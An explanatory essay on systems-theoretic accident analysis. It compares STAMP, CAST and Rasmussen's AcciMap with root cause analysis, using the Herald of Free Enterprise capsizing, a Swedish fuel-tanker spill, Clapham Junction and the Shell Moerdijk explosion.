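# Systems-Theoretic Accident Analysis: STAMP, CAST and AcciMaps

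## From chains of events to systems of control

Systems-theoretic accident analysis explains accidents by a breakdown of control over a hazard. "Control" here includes not only valves and switches but also the work of operators, the decisions of their managers, the rules of a regulator and the laws behind those rules. The AcciMap, a diagram that places the factors behind an accident on levels from government down to machinery, grew out of the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Nancy Leveson set out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a procedure for applying that theory. AcciMaps and CAST both came out of dissatisfaction with the older practice of tracing an accident back event by event until a cause turns up. Hospitals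 and much of industry do this under the name of root cause analysis (RCA).

### Chains of events

Suppose a small dye factory heats its batches in a steel pressure vessel. A fitter skips the yearly inspection of the relief valve, which releases excess pressure, and the valve corrodes. One afternoon the operator leaves the steam on while she takes a phone call. The pressure rises, the valve sticks shut, the vessel bursts, and a fragment breaks a colleague's arm.

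An investigator who thinks in event chains writes these events down in order, each as the direct effect of the one before, and looks for a link that someone could have removed. If the fitter had done the inspection, the valve would have opened, and if the operator had shut off the steam, the valve would not have mattered. This method is attractive because every link suggests a remedy. For a very similar textbook case, a tank that rusts and ruptures, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) lists the usual remedies: coating the metal against moisture, making it thicker, fitting a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lowering the operating pressure as the tank ages, and putting up mesh to catch fragments. She grants that this works well for simple physical failures, but objects that the chain omits factors such as the financial pressure that might lead a plant to keep running an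 old tank at full pressure.

RCA is a family of practices that apply this kind of reasoning. In the simplest, a team asks "why?" five times in a row and writes down the last answer. Many teams draw a fishbone diagram, with the mishap at the head and a bone for each kind of contributing factor: equipment, staff, the task, the working environment and management. For the dye works, the corroded valve would go on one bone and the phone call on another. The layout helps a team consider every category, but it doesn't show how a factor on one bone affects a factor on another.

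Better versions of root cause analysis (RCA) go well beyond the person nearest the accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the ten-stage process that the US Department of Veterans Affairs has refined for its hospitals, which runs from a first flow diagram through interviews to a diagram of causes and effects and a list of actions. Under its rules, every human error has a preceding cause, and a violation of procedure cannot count as a root cause. Describing RCA as a way of blaming operators is therefore unfair to the technique, but it is a fairer description of some of the practice. Wong and Pawlicki also report that it is not uncommon for hospital teams to stop at the human error. Researchers who compare a systems method with RCA therefore need to specify which version of RCA was used and who carried it out.

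Some of these fuller versions draw on the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Each slice of cheese stands for a safeguard, each hole stands for a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A weakness can be an "active failure", such as a slip by a front-line worker, or a "latent condition" further from the front line, such as poor training or understaffing.

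### Where to stop

Suppose a fitter skipped an inspection because his manager had cut maintenance hours. The manager cut them because a competitor had lowered its prices, and he could do so unnoticed because the regulator visits plants of that size once in ten years. The frequency of those visits depends in turn on the regulator's budget. Each of these causes has causes of its own, and nothing in the events marks one of them as the root. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that finding causes after the fact depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule".

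Drawing partly on Rasmussen, *Engineering a Safer World* lists the stop-rules investigators use when tracing causes backwards. They stop at a familiar type of event, a departure from some standard, or the first thing they feel able to fix. Sometimes they run out of information, most often at a person, because it is hard to backtrack "through" a human being; Rasmussen gives this as the reason so many investigations end with the operator. Sometimes they stop because the next step back would embarrass the organisation paying for the inquiry. The stopping point also depends on the investigation's purpose. In the dye works story, an insurer who wants to know who pays and an engineer designing the next relief valve could stop at different points without either getting a fact wrong.

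The choice of where to stop tracing a chain of events can have consequences. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way and took the control cables with it, but the pilot had practised flying the aircraft on its engines alone and landed safely. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed in the same way, and 346 people died. Leveson uses the case to argue against event chains, but it supports that argument less clearly than she suggests, because others looked at the same events and asked for the redesign. The fault lay in where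 McDonnell Douglas, an interested party, chose to stop tracing the causes.

Before a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the pilots of an American Airlines 757 asked to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo. One of them then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes the entry or the turn, but Leveson lists seven explanations for how one led to the other. The pilot did not check the new course, and his colleague did not check the entry. The printed chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon, and the computer did not indicate that it had picked a distant one. The airline's training had not covered duplicate codes, the chart supplier had not warned its customers about the mismatch, and no worldwide standard governed such databases. Any one of these explanations is enough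 to complete the chain, so an investigator's choice among them may reflect the investigator more than the crash. Leveson concludes that preventing similar accidents requires taking all seven into account.

Analysts who use systems methods must still decide where to stop. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for using STAMP to find hazards before an accident, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around whatever its designers have some control over. This is also a stop-rule, but it is explicit and tends to set the limit well beyond the operator.

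### The feedback loop

An event-chain investigator starts from an event, but Leveson starts from a safety constraint, which is a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. At the dye works, the constraint might be that the pressure in the vessel must stay below ten bar. The investigator then has to find out who or what was supposed to keep the pressure below that limit, and why that did not work.

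The usual answer is a feedback control loop. A household thermostat is the stock example, used in the *guidance on STPA* (2024) from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. The thermostat senses the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating to hold a target. In the dye works, the operator is the controller. Opening or closing the steam supply is her control action, the vessel is the controlled process, and the pressure gauge reading is her feedback. The loop also includes a process model, which is the controller's picture of the state of the controlled process. In software, this may be a few stored values; in a person, it is a mental model. The operator acts on her mental model because she has no other access to the vessel. If the gauge has stuck at six bar, she will leave the steam on when the actual pressure is eleven, which is sensible given what she knows.

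Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. An investigator can ask whether the operator knew the limit, whether she could have shut off the steam in time, what she believed about the pressure, and what the instruments showed her. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the signal for one valve reflected the electrical power to it and not its position, so the operators misunderstood the plant's state even though the signal worked as designed.

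This way of thinking is most useful where nothing has broken. Leveson retells a case from a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The catalyst had just been added, and the cooling water had only begun to increase. The water stayed at a low flow, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

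The sensor, the software and the relief valve had all met their specifications, and more reliable parts would have changed nothing. The design lacked a constraint requiring water to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. To enforce it, the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A defender of RCA can reply that "the programmers received a bad instruction" is a good link in a causal chain, and that a team that kept asking why would reach it. That seems right. The disagreement is about where each approach directs an investigator's attention, and an investigator who searches that plant for a failed component will not find one.

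### Managers and regulators as controllers

The same control loop applies to people who never touch the vessel. A plant manager controls the operator and the fitter, and a regulator controls the company. Each issues instructions or rules, receives feedback, and acts on an understanding of the situation that may be wrong.

| Controller | What goes down | What comes back | A false picture that lets the hazard grow |
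|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steam on or off | Gauge reading | The pressure is normal |
| Plant manager | Work instructions, training, maintenance hours | Logs, incident reports | The fitter inspects the relief valve every year |
| Regulator | Rules, permits, penalties | Company reports, site visits | The plant keeps to its maintenance plan |

Leveson calls the whole stack the control structure. It reaches up to the legislature and has a second branch for the people who designed and built the equipment, since a manufacturer has to tell the plant how it assumed the vessel would be used. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, control between two levels can fail because nobody is responsible for a constraint, the instruction is poor, the level below does not carry it out, or news of these problems does not travel back up. At the dye works, the manager cut the maintenance hours and had no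 report showing which jobs the fitter then dropped. The regulator had read the maintenance plan but never looked at the valve.

Influence in such a structure also runs in loops, which a straight chain represents poorly. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of hospital staff who act unsafely partly because their department has written a flawed procedure, and the procedure stays flawed partly because staff under-report their unsafe acts. A diagram with a single starting point has to leave out one of these two influences.

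### Two theories and their tools

Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where his group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, recounts how accident records shifted their attention from the machinery to the operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually to managers and legislators. He came to treat risk management as one control problem that spans all these levels, in which competition pushes everyone a little closer to the limit of what is safe. Leveson, an engineer in MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics, often returns to software in her argument. She acknowledges building on the upper levels of Rasmussen's model. She extends the idea of control down into the equipment itself and includes design and development, whereas he had concentrated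 on operations.

Leveson and Rasmussen both explain what people did by the situation they were in, and both expect an accident to involve several levels of an organisation and usually some outside it. They differ over whether to model accidents as chains of events. Leveson points out that Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung still modelled the flow of events within and between levels as causes leading to effects. An AcciMap therefore has arrows from cause to effect, like a familiar causal diagram that covers many more levels, while Leveson's control structure shows who instructs whom and who reports to whom.

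Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), calls STAMP "a theoretical causality model, not a tool". Analysts use CAST to apply it to accidents that have happened, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in advance. The AcciMap is related to Rasmussen's framework in much the same way. A fault in a CAST analysis may therefore come from the theory, the procedure or the analyst.

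Researchers also disagree about which methods count as systemic, so that label is a weak guide to what an investigator will find with a method. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of published analyses, lists the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme for sorting human and organisational failures, as one of the four widely used systems methods. Leveson and Thomas class it as an event-chain technique, along with the Swiss cheese model, which they regard as essentially a row of dominoes.

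### What "better" could mean

Supporters of CAST and the AcciMap say these methods work better than RCA. That could mean at least five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The number of contributing factors analysts find is the easiest difference between methods to measure, because anyone can count them. Wong and Pawlicki report that comparisons in healthcare have found more causal factors with CAST than with RCA, and that nobody in healthcare had compared RCA with the AcciMap. But a longer list may include duplicates, trivia and guesses, and analysts who are prompted for factors at six levels will tend to list some at every level.

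Researchers use "reliability" to mean the extent to which different analysts agree. If two competent teams apply the same method to the same accident file and find different causes, readers have reason to question how much either result reflects the accident.

An analysis is valid if its findings are correct. Validity is hard to test because there is no known correct account of an accident to check the findings against. Researchers usually compare an analysis with one by experts, who may also be mistaken. Some studies use "validity" to mean only that two methods agree, which is a weaker standard.

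An accurate analysis can still lead to weak recommendations. *The problem with root cause analysis*, a critique of hospital practice, describes a routine cataract operation in which the surgical team implanted the wrong lens. The RCA found that there had been two lenses in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had picked it. One repeat is little evidence about error rates, but the remedy plainly still relied on someone paying attention when choosing the lens.

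Patients and dye workers care about whether a method reduces accidents, which is by far the hardest thing to show. Serious accidents are rare, so a single plant may take decades to have enough of them to compare. A company that adopts a new method after a disaster will often replace managers, spend more on maintenance and buy new equipment in the same year, so any drop in accidents that follows could be partly due to these changes, or to luck.

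## The Herald of Free Enterprise and a tanker spill: how an AcciMap is made

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. It passed the outer harbour wall, picked up speed and capsized four minutes later. The British government's case page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193, five more than the court of inquiry had confirmed in its report that September. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his quarters. He had opened them on arrival, supervised some cleaning and maintenance, gone to lie down, and missed the call to stations.

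An analysis that traces a chain of events could stop with him. In a 1997 paper, Rasmussen used the accident to argue for a wider view. Several departments and firms had each tried, at different times, to save time or money, and none could see how their decisions would combine. Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in the same paper, using a road accident in Sweden as the example.

### What each department had decided

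Rasmussen drew the capsizing as a tree with six branches: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. The details of the branches come from the court report, which Rasmussen and Svedung annotate point by point in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000).

The Herald's builders designed it for the Dover to Calais route, where the berths could load both car decks. The berth at Zeebrugge had only one level. After the company moved the ferry there, the crew had to raise the ramp to reach the upper deck, and at high tide they had to flood the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The high-capacity pumps did not serve those tanks. A chief engineer complained that pumping took about half the normal passage time and asked for better pumps, but a director thought he was exaggerating. On the night of the accident, the ferry left with its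 bow about 0.8 metres deeper than its stern.

Other branches of the tree concern weight. After modifications, the ship was about 250 tons heavier than the builders' first estimate. Freight vehicles carried an average excess load of 13 per cent, and captains had protested about sailings with up to 250 passengers too many.

The company also pressed its officers to sail on time, writing in one memo that "sailing late out of Zeebrugge isn't on". Officers therefore went up to the bridge as soon as loading ended instead of spending three minutes watching the doors close. Because the crossing took four and a half hours and left officers more time to rest, the company had cut the deck officers under the master from three to two. It did not revise its standing orders for the new route, and those orders did not mention the doors.

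A separate instruction required the loading officer to make sure that the doors were secure. Officers had come to interpret this as meaning that somebody should be at the controls. The second officer was in charge of loading that evening until he heard the chief officer giving orders over the radio and assumed that the chief officer had taken over. The bosun, the last man on the car deck, left the doors open because closing them had never been his job. The captain heard of no problem and, under the standing orders, assumed that the ship was ready. He accelerated to 18 knots, and at that speed the bow wave was high enough to flood the deck.

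This evidence supports only part of Rasmussen's argument. People in different offices were each pursuing their own target, but some of them could see the danger. Captains had written to the company about the ship's trim, passenger numbers, unreadable draught marks and officer turnover. One had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed. A colleague who saw his memo asked whether the bridge needed a light to know if "the deck storekeeper is awake and sober". No single memo described the whole combination of problems, but the company had information about most of them. The tree also includes the excess weight, although Rasmussen and Svedung wrote in their notes on the court report that overloading did not contribute to the accident.

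### Why work drifts towards the edge

In Rasmussen's general account, the possible ways of doing a job form a space with three edges. Beyond one the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload is more than the staff will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people constantly vary what they do as conditions change and they try out small improvements. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jitter of particles in a gas. The variation has no direction by itself, but managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work towards the edge of safe performance.

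An officer who leaves the car deck three minutes early helps the ship sail on time and saves himself a wait. Nothing bad happens, so he does it again, and soon everyone does. Rasmussen thinks nearly all work is done this way. The people who write instructions cannot foresee every condition on the job, and staff never follow the rules to the letter in normal work. Civil servants can even disrupt work without striking by following the rules exactly. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule.

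Rasmussen argues that layered safeguards may not protect against this, because one can fail with no visible effect, so nobody repairs it. Each person's safety margin also comes to depend on whether others have neglected their own precautions. The captain of the Herald could safely sail without a report if the loading officer had watched the doors close, and the loading officer could safely leave early if the assistant bosun was at his post. Rasmussen expects such defences to decay together under steady pressure on costs. Wong and Pawlicki add that an extra layer may fail for the same reason as the first. In an overstretched clinic, the second physicist to check a radiation plan is as rushed as the first and may miss the same item.

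The 1988 rail collision at Clapham Junction in London, which Rasmussen and Svedung also annotate, illustrates this decay better than the ferry does. A technician who was rewiring a signal left an old wire connected at one end. Two weeks later he disturbed it while working on the same rack, and the next morning the signal failed to stop a train from running towards another. The formal procedure required him to cut back old wires and tape the ends, but this was not general practice. In his sixteen years with the railway, nobody had taught him to do a separate wire count when he finished, and nobody had checked his work. His supervisor was busy with another team, and the testing engineer did not realise that he was responsible for an independent wire count. The railway had been warned in 1985, when wiring faults that a wire count would have found caused three signal failures at Oxted. It responded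 with some paperwork and a new testing team, which it understaffed. In both accidents the decay was hidden from the person doing the job but much less hidden from the organisation.

If Rasmussen is right, people will adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, and a safety campaign will work only while somebody keeps pushing against the other pressures. He would rather make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there. Rasmussen and Svedung describe a small trial of such feedback in a warehouse, where the failures were wrong deliveries rather than accidents. The firm began to tell some twenty goods handlers which customer complaints concerned their own work. Over eight months the rate of wrong articles fell steadily, but missing articles and wrong quantities became more frequent in busy months. They report no comparison group, and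 the mixed result suggests that feedback helped less where work pressure caused the mistakes.

Rasmussen's evidence for the drift comes from court reports of accidents such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so it does not show how often competition leads companies towards unsafe work. To find that out, researchers would also have to study firms that faced the same competition and had no accident.

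Competition also affects the organisations above the company. Rasmussen used studies of tanker and ferry accidents to map conflicts in the shipping industry. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition weakened the insurers and national administrations that might have held shipowners to a standard, and owners gained influence over the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships. An AcciMap can include these influences, which a tree of one company's decisions leaves out.

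### The tanker on road 29

At 10:30 on the morning of 18 January 1994, a truck and trailer were carrying 30 tons of fuel oil along road 29 in Blekinge, in southern Sweden. The road is seven metres wide and winds beside a stream, the Mieån. It had been snowing heavily since nine. The driver saw another truck standing across the road and tried to stop. His trailer slid into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder, which broke open three of the tank's four compartments. About 15 cubic metres of oil ran into the ditch and from there into marshy ground beside the stream. The water intake for Karlshamn, a municipality of 28,000 people, was 25 kilometres downstream.

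The AcciMap of this accident has six levels. Time runs from left to right, and the sequence of physical events sits near the bottom.

| Level | Some of its boxes in the tanker case |
|---|---|
| 1. Government policy and budgeting | National transport policy |
| 2. Regulatory bodies and associations | Rules on dangerous goods, tank design and road building |
| 3. Local government and company management | Regional development plans, planning criteria |
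| 4. Technical and operational management | Planning of road maintenance |
| 5. Physical processes and people's actions | Driver loses control, trailer goes into ditch, tank ruptures |
| 6. Equipment and surroundings | Narrow road, boulder at the roadside |

Rasmussen and Svedung build the map around a "critical event", the moment when the hazard escapes control, which in this case is the rupture of the tank. One path leads back from the rupture through the driver's loss of control to the slippery road, then up to road maintenance, the planning of that maintenance, the staff and equipment available, and a budget.

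A second path starts from the tank's low resistance to impact. It leads to the tank's design and the supplier's usual practice, and then to the supplier's interest in keeping costs down and the design regulations. A stronger tank might not have spilled anything when the vehicle skidded on the ice.

Another path starts with the route. A truck full of oil was on a bad road beside a water supply because of how the transport had been scheduled. The haulier's policy, its competitors and the rules on dangerous goods all influenced the schedule. The danger was well known. Local land-use and rescue plans had covered it, and a month before the spill the county had published recommendations on routes for dangerous goods and called for prompt safety measures on that stretch of road.

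Rasmussen's 1997 version of the map presents several decisions as yes-or-no questions, such as whether road maintenance was effective, so a reader can see where a different answer would have diverted the accident. The 2000 version drops the questions and shows only the harmful side effect of each decision.

The map continues with what happened to the oil. The driver raised the alarm at 11.09, and the rescue crew arrived at 11.50. They caught most of the spill in the marsh, but the barriers in the stream failed because of ice and fast water, and four days later there was oil at the water intake. The municipality laid ten parallel pipes from a lake near the waterworks and used them to supply residents with water for two months. Two fish farms lost 500 to 600 fish, and another 30 tons of fish tasted of oil. The accident cost about 1.1 million euros. An analysis that ended with the ruptured tank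 would have left out the failure of the barriers and the success of the pipes, which depended on equipment, organisation and enough time to install them.

The upper part of the map rests on much thinner evidence than the lower part. Rasmussen and Svedung support the map with nineteen numbered notes, taken mainly from the county's accident report. The notes give times, distances and quantities of oil, but none mentions a maintenance budget, the haulier's competitors, the driver's training or the tank supplier's costs. The boxes on those subjects name decisions that could plausibly have mattered. Rasmussen and Svedung are open about this choice. They write that because an AcciMap is for improving systems, its standard will "not be a truthful representation of facts" but the identification of everyone who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently. That standard is reasonable for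 a list of people to interview but too low for a published finding about why an accident happened. A reader who sees only the diagram cannot tell which boxes are backed by evidence and which are only plausible.

### Ten steps

Rasmussen and Svedung described phases of work, not a detailed procedure for drawing the map. In Svedung and Rasmussen, in *Graphic representation of accident scenarios*, they say outright that they are not offering a fully developed and tested tool. Other researchers have since supplied instructions. Wong and Pawlicki give the latest guidelines, which have ten steps:

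1. Decide the aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Collect the data.
3. Adapt the six levels to the case.
4. Draw an ActorMap.
5. Lay out the flow of events.
6. Identify the contributing factors.
7. Place each factor on its level.
8. Connect the factors with arrows.
9. Review and finish the diagram.
10. Ask subject experts to review it.

An ActorMap shows the people and organisations responsible for safety, arranged on the same levels as an AcciMap, but not what they did. Rasmussen and Svedung's ActorMap for dangerous goods on Swedish roads has seven ministries at the top, then agencies, unions and local authorities, and then the companies that make, pack, forward and receive the goods. They drew it after combining the AcciMaps of several accidents into a general one, and used it to decide whom to interview. They then added the lines of communication to make an "InfoMap", which helps to find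 weak links. The current guidelines put the ActorMap before the search for factors, so that the analyst has a list of people to ask about, including some whom the accident report may not mention.

Wong and Pawlicki apply the steps to a radiotherapy error, filling in some plausible details themselves. A patient with rectal cancer had refused the small tattoo that staff normally use to position the beam, so they used a temporary mark on the skin. The intended reference point was the tip of the tailbone, ten centimetres away, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. To keep the example short, Wong and Pawlicki use only three levels: departmental management, clinical processes, and equipment and surroundings. Their ActorMap has the medical director and chief physicist at the top, then the therapists and treatment planner, and below them the data sheet and the positioning mark. When they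 look for contributing factors, they find confusing terms on the data sheet and trace them to management, which had introduced the sheet without enough thought about how people would use it, and had allowed positioning by the tailbone without providing the resources to do it safely.

None of the ten steps produces a recommendation. Wong and Pawlicki treat making recommendations as implied, so a hospital that adopts the method still has to decide how to use the finished map to make a change in the clinic.

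### What an arrow asserts

An arrow from one box to another means that the first helped to bring about the second. Near the bottom of a map, a simple test is to ask whether the second would still have happened without the first, with everything else unchanged. For example, the tank would probably have stayed whole without the boulder.

The test becomes hard to apply higher up the map. Road 29 was salted at 9.15, a quarter of an hour after the heavy snow began, and by 10.30 snow covered it. Nobody can say whether a bigger budget would have brought a second salting to that bend within the hour. The arrow from the budget therefore means only that money affects maintenance and maintenance affects the state of the road. Rasmussen and Svedung's key to the symbols includes a plain "influence" alongside direct and indirect consequences, but the lines look much alike in a finished map, and different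 analysts may well draw different ones.

An arrow does not mean that the first factor was sufficient, or that it mattered more than the others pointing at the same box. It does not imply blame either. Rasmussen and Svedung want every organisation that helped to prepare the accident on the map, "whether or not they have violated rules". Their key also has a symbol for a precondition that the analyst has decided not to trace further. The symbol shows readers where the analyst stopped, but does not help the analyst decide where to stop.

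### How users changed the format

*'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, reviewed 26 AcciMap studies from 2000 to 2015. The accidents studied included a gas plant explosion in Australia, an E. coli outbreak in a Canadian town and a police shooting in London. Most studies kept the standard six levels, sometimes with new names, such as a level for hospital management. The maps had an average of 38 causal factors, with a range of 7 to 71. The number varied partly because one analyst wanted an overview and another wanted a minute-by-minute account.

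Two studies also added logic gates, the symbols engineers use to show whether causes must act together or whether one is enough. Others added a timeline, or combined the map with Reason's Swiss cheese model or a ready-made list of error types. One team turned the AcciMap into the "Impromap", for accidents in which staff had to improvise. A few studies compared AcciMaps with other methods, including STAMP. Only one of the 26, on a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, is listed as a comparison with RCA. Two analysts each used a different method, and three other researchers and a group of outdoor-activity experts then reviewed the results. Because each method had only one analyst, a difference between the two analyses could come from the analysts as easily as from the methods.

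Fifteen of the 26 studies gave no details of how the analysts had made the map. This is the review's most worrying finding, because a reader of those studies cannot tell whether a map with 71 factors reflects a complicated accident or an analyst who included factors too freely. Waterson and colleagues also cite Kate Branford, who found in her doctoral research that AcciMap analyses do not always correctly identify an accident's causes or the best corrective actions. She and two colleagues later wrote guidelines to improve the analyses.

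Waterson and colleagues, who all actively use the method, suggest that such concerns may partly miss the point. They see the AcciMap as general and simple, which makes it easy to learn and good for explaining an accident to outsiders, and they accept that it may not be accurate. They also say that researchers use it partly to persuade people in fields where blaming one person is still normal. This is a fair defence of the AcciMap as a way to start a discussion, but it does not help a regulator decide which of 38 factors to spend money on.

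### Would something else have sunk the ferry?

Rasmussen argues from his account of drift that if an extra safety measure had removed the "root cause" of an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it at another time. If he is right, much of what RCA teams recommend is wasted effort.

The Herald case offers some support. According to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* by the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of ships, ferries of the same company had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Management knew of some of these cases and did not tell the other captains. The club also notes that the captain was relying on the system that all the ferry's previous captains had used. So the dangerous situation kept recurring, and waking one assistant bosun would not have ended it. But none of those five departures ended in a capsizing, which required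 other conditions as well. On the night of the accident, the bow was low and the captain went faster than was usual for a ship trimmed that way.

Rasmussen's argument holds for measures that remove one trigger among many, but much less well for a measure that blocks the step they share. Punishing the man who slept would not prevent a confused handover or a jammed door from causing another sailing with the door open. The light on the bridge would have warned the captain in all of these cases, and it was a small technical fix that an ordinary RCA could well recommend.

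Even among triggers, the effect of removing one depends on how often each would cause an accident. Suppose that four independent mishaps could each sink a ferry, and that each happens on average once in twenty years. An accident can then be expected about every five years, and removing one of the four lengthens the average wait only to six years and eight months. But if one of them accounts for nine tenths of the risk, removing it lengthens the wait from five years to fifty. We can't rerun the evening with the assistant bosun awake, and a single accident shows only which trigger came first on that occasion, not how often each one occurs.

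The company could have gathered better evidence from its fleet by logging every departure with an open door and the reason for it, and by comparing ships that had a warning light with ships that did not. Rasmussen would have a good case if the reasons were many and equally common, and if ships that had fixed only one of them did little better than the rest. He would also need to set a time limit. He says the next accident may come at any "point in time", so ten years without an accident after a repair would not count against his claim.

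## Two chemical plants: the Shell Moerdijk explosion and a fertilizer plant fire

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical works in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, were restarting a unit after a short maintenance stop. At 22:48 one of its reactors exploded, and a connected vessel exploded twenty seconds later. The blast threw parts of the reactor 250 metres, and people heard it 20 kilometres away. The pressure wave and burning catalyst pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

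The Dutch Safety Board, a public body that investigates accidents, reported on the explosion in 2015. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, then reanalysed it from the Board's report for a European exercise that compared methods of accident analysis. She shows her work at every stage, which makes this a good case for learning CAST. The procedure has six parts:

1. Define the hazards and the safety constraints that should have prevented them.
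2. Model the control structure at the time of the accident.
3. List the events and the questions they raise.
4. Start with the physical equipment and move up, asking of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did unsafely and why.
5. Examine what affects the whole structure, such as coordination and change over time.
6. Derive recommendations.

### Hazards, constraints and the control structure

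In CAST, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson names two for Moerdijk: exposure of workers or the public to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire. For an explosion or fire, the constraints are that the chemicals must stay under control at all times, warnings and other measures must protect people, and somebody must be able to respond effectively. These constraints would fit almost any chemical plant, but they let the analyst ask who was supposed to enforce each one.

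The chemical process is at the bottom of the control structure. The automatic process control system, the operators, and the plant's operations and safety managers are above it. Above them are the parent company's executives, its safety managers, and Shell Projects and Technology, which designed the plant and licensed the process. The catalyst supplier is to one side. Dutch regulators oversee both the company and a separate branch for the emergency services.

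Leveson had to guess at much of this, using the Board's report, Shell's website and her knowledge of the industry. She writes that her diagram "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell", but argues that the mismatch matters little because somebody ought to hold each responsibility. Her argument is a good enough basis for recommending that Shell assign a duty to someone, but a poor basis for concluding that a particular department neglected it.

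### The reactor

The unit had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Liquid ethylbenzene trickled over the pellets and carried heat away. After replacing the pellets, the operators had to soak them in ethylbenzene, warm the unit, and only then let in hydrogen. The explosion happened while they were warming the unit.

Some of the pellets had stayed dry. Too little nitrogen was flowing to help spread the liquid, and the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor was unstable, falling almost to zero twice in the last hour. In the dry zones, ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst and produced heat that nothing carried away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots. As they grew hotter, the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and gave off gas. The heat sped up the reactions, which produced more heat, leading to a thermal runaway.

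The gas should have left through an outlet to the flare, a tower where the plant burns off waste gas. But the liquid in one of the separation vessels had risen too high, and an automatic device had closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The device worked as designed. With the outlet closed, the gas was trapped, and the pressure rose from 7 bar to more than 93 bar within about two minutes. The relief valves could not release gas that fast, because the designers had chosen them to handle a fault in the hydrogen supply.

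Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. More reliable parts would not have helped here or at the English plant where the computer held back the cooling water.

The claim that everything worked as designed is well supported for the valves and vessels, but not for the software. The outlet had already closed once that night and reopened. Leveson writes in one place that the control system reset it and in another that somebody reopened it by hand. When it closed a second time, it stayed shut. The Safety Board could not explain why there was no reset, and Leveson recommended examining the software closely. In her 2026 paper, however, she describes the missing automatic reset as a design decision.

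### The operators

The operators began to circulate ethylbenzene at 20:15 and decided to start heating at 20:56. By 21:00 the flow to the second reactor was becoming unstable and the temperature seemed to be rising too slowly, so at about 21:30 the panel operator added more heat. The gas outlet closed at 22:16 and nobody reopened it. A temperature alarm sounded 23 seconds before the explosion.

The Board found that the operators had opportunities to stabilise or halt the process and did not take them, according to *Moerdijk Explosion*, a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance. Leveson accepts that the operators acted unsafely in several ways, but says that many accident analyses stop there. In CAST, the analyst also records what the operators believed and the conditions they were working in.

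| Responsibility | Unsafe action | Process model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the unit slowly | Added heat shortly before the temperature climbed steeply | The reactors were warming too slowly | The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising |
| Adjust the gas and liquid flows | Let the nitrogen flow stay too low | The nitrogen flow was not critical | The work instructions did not mention it |
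| Respond to unsafe conditions | Did not stop the process | Alarms and swings in pressure were normal in a restart | Earlier restarts had been unstable too, and alarms had sounded throughout the shift |
| Control the release of gas | Did not reopen the outlet | Unknown | Unknown; the operators had many other tasks |

The panel operator and the team leader were experienced in normal production, but neither had restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happens only once every three or four years. Shell's safety report required experienced operators for startups. The control system could regulate heating automatically during production, but in a restart the operators had to coordinate several flows by hand, and each flow disturbed the others.

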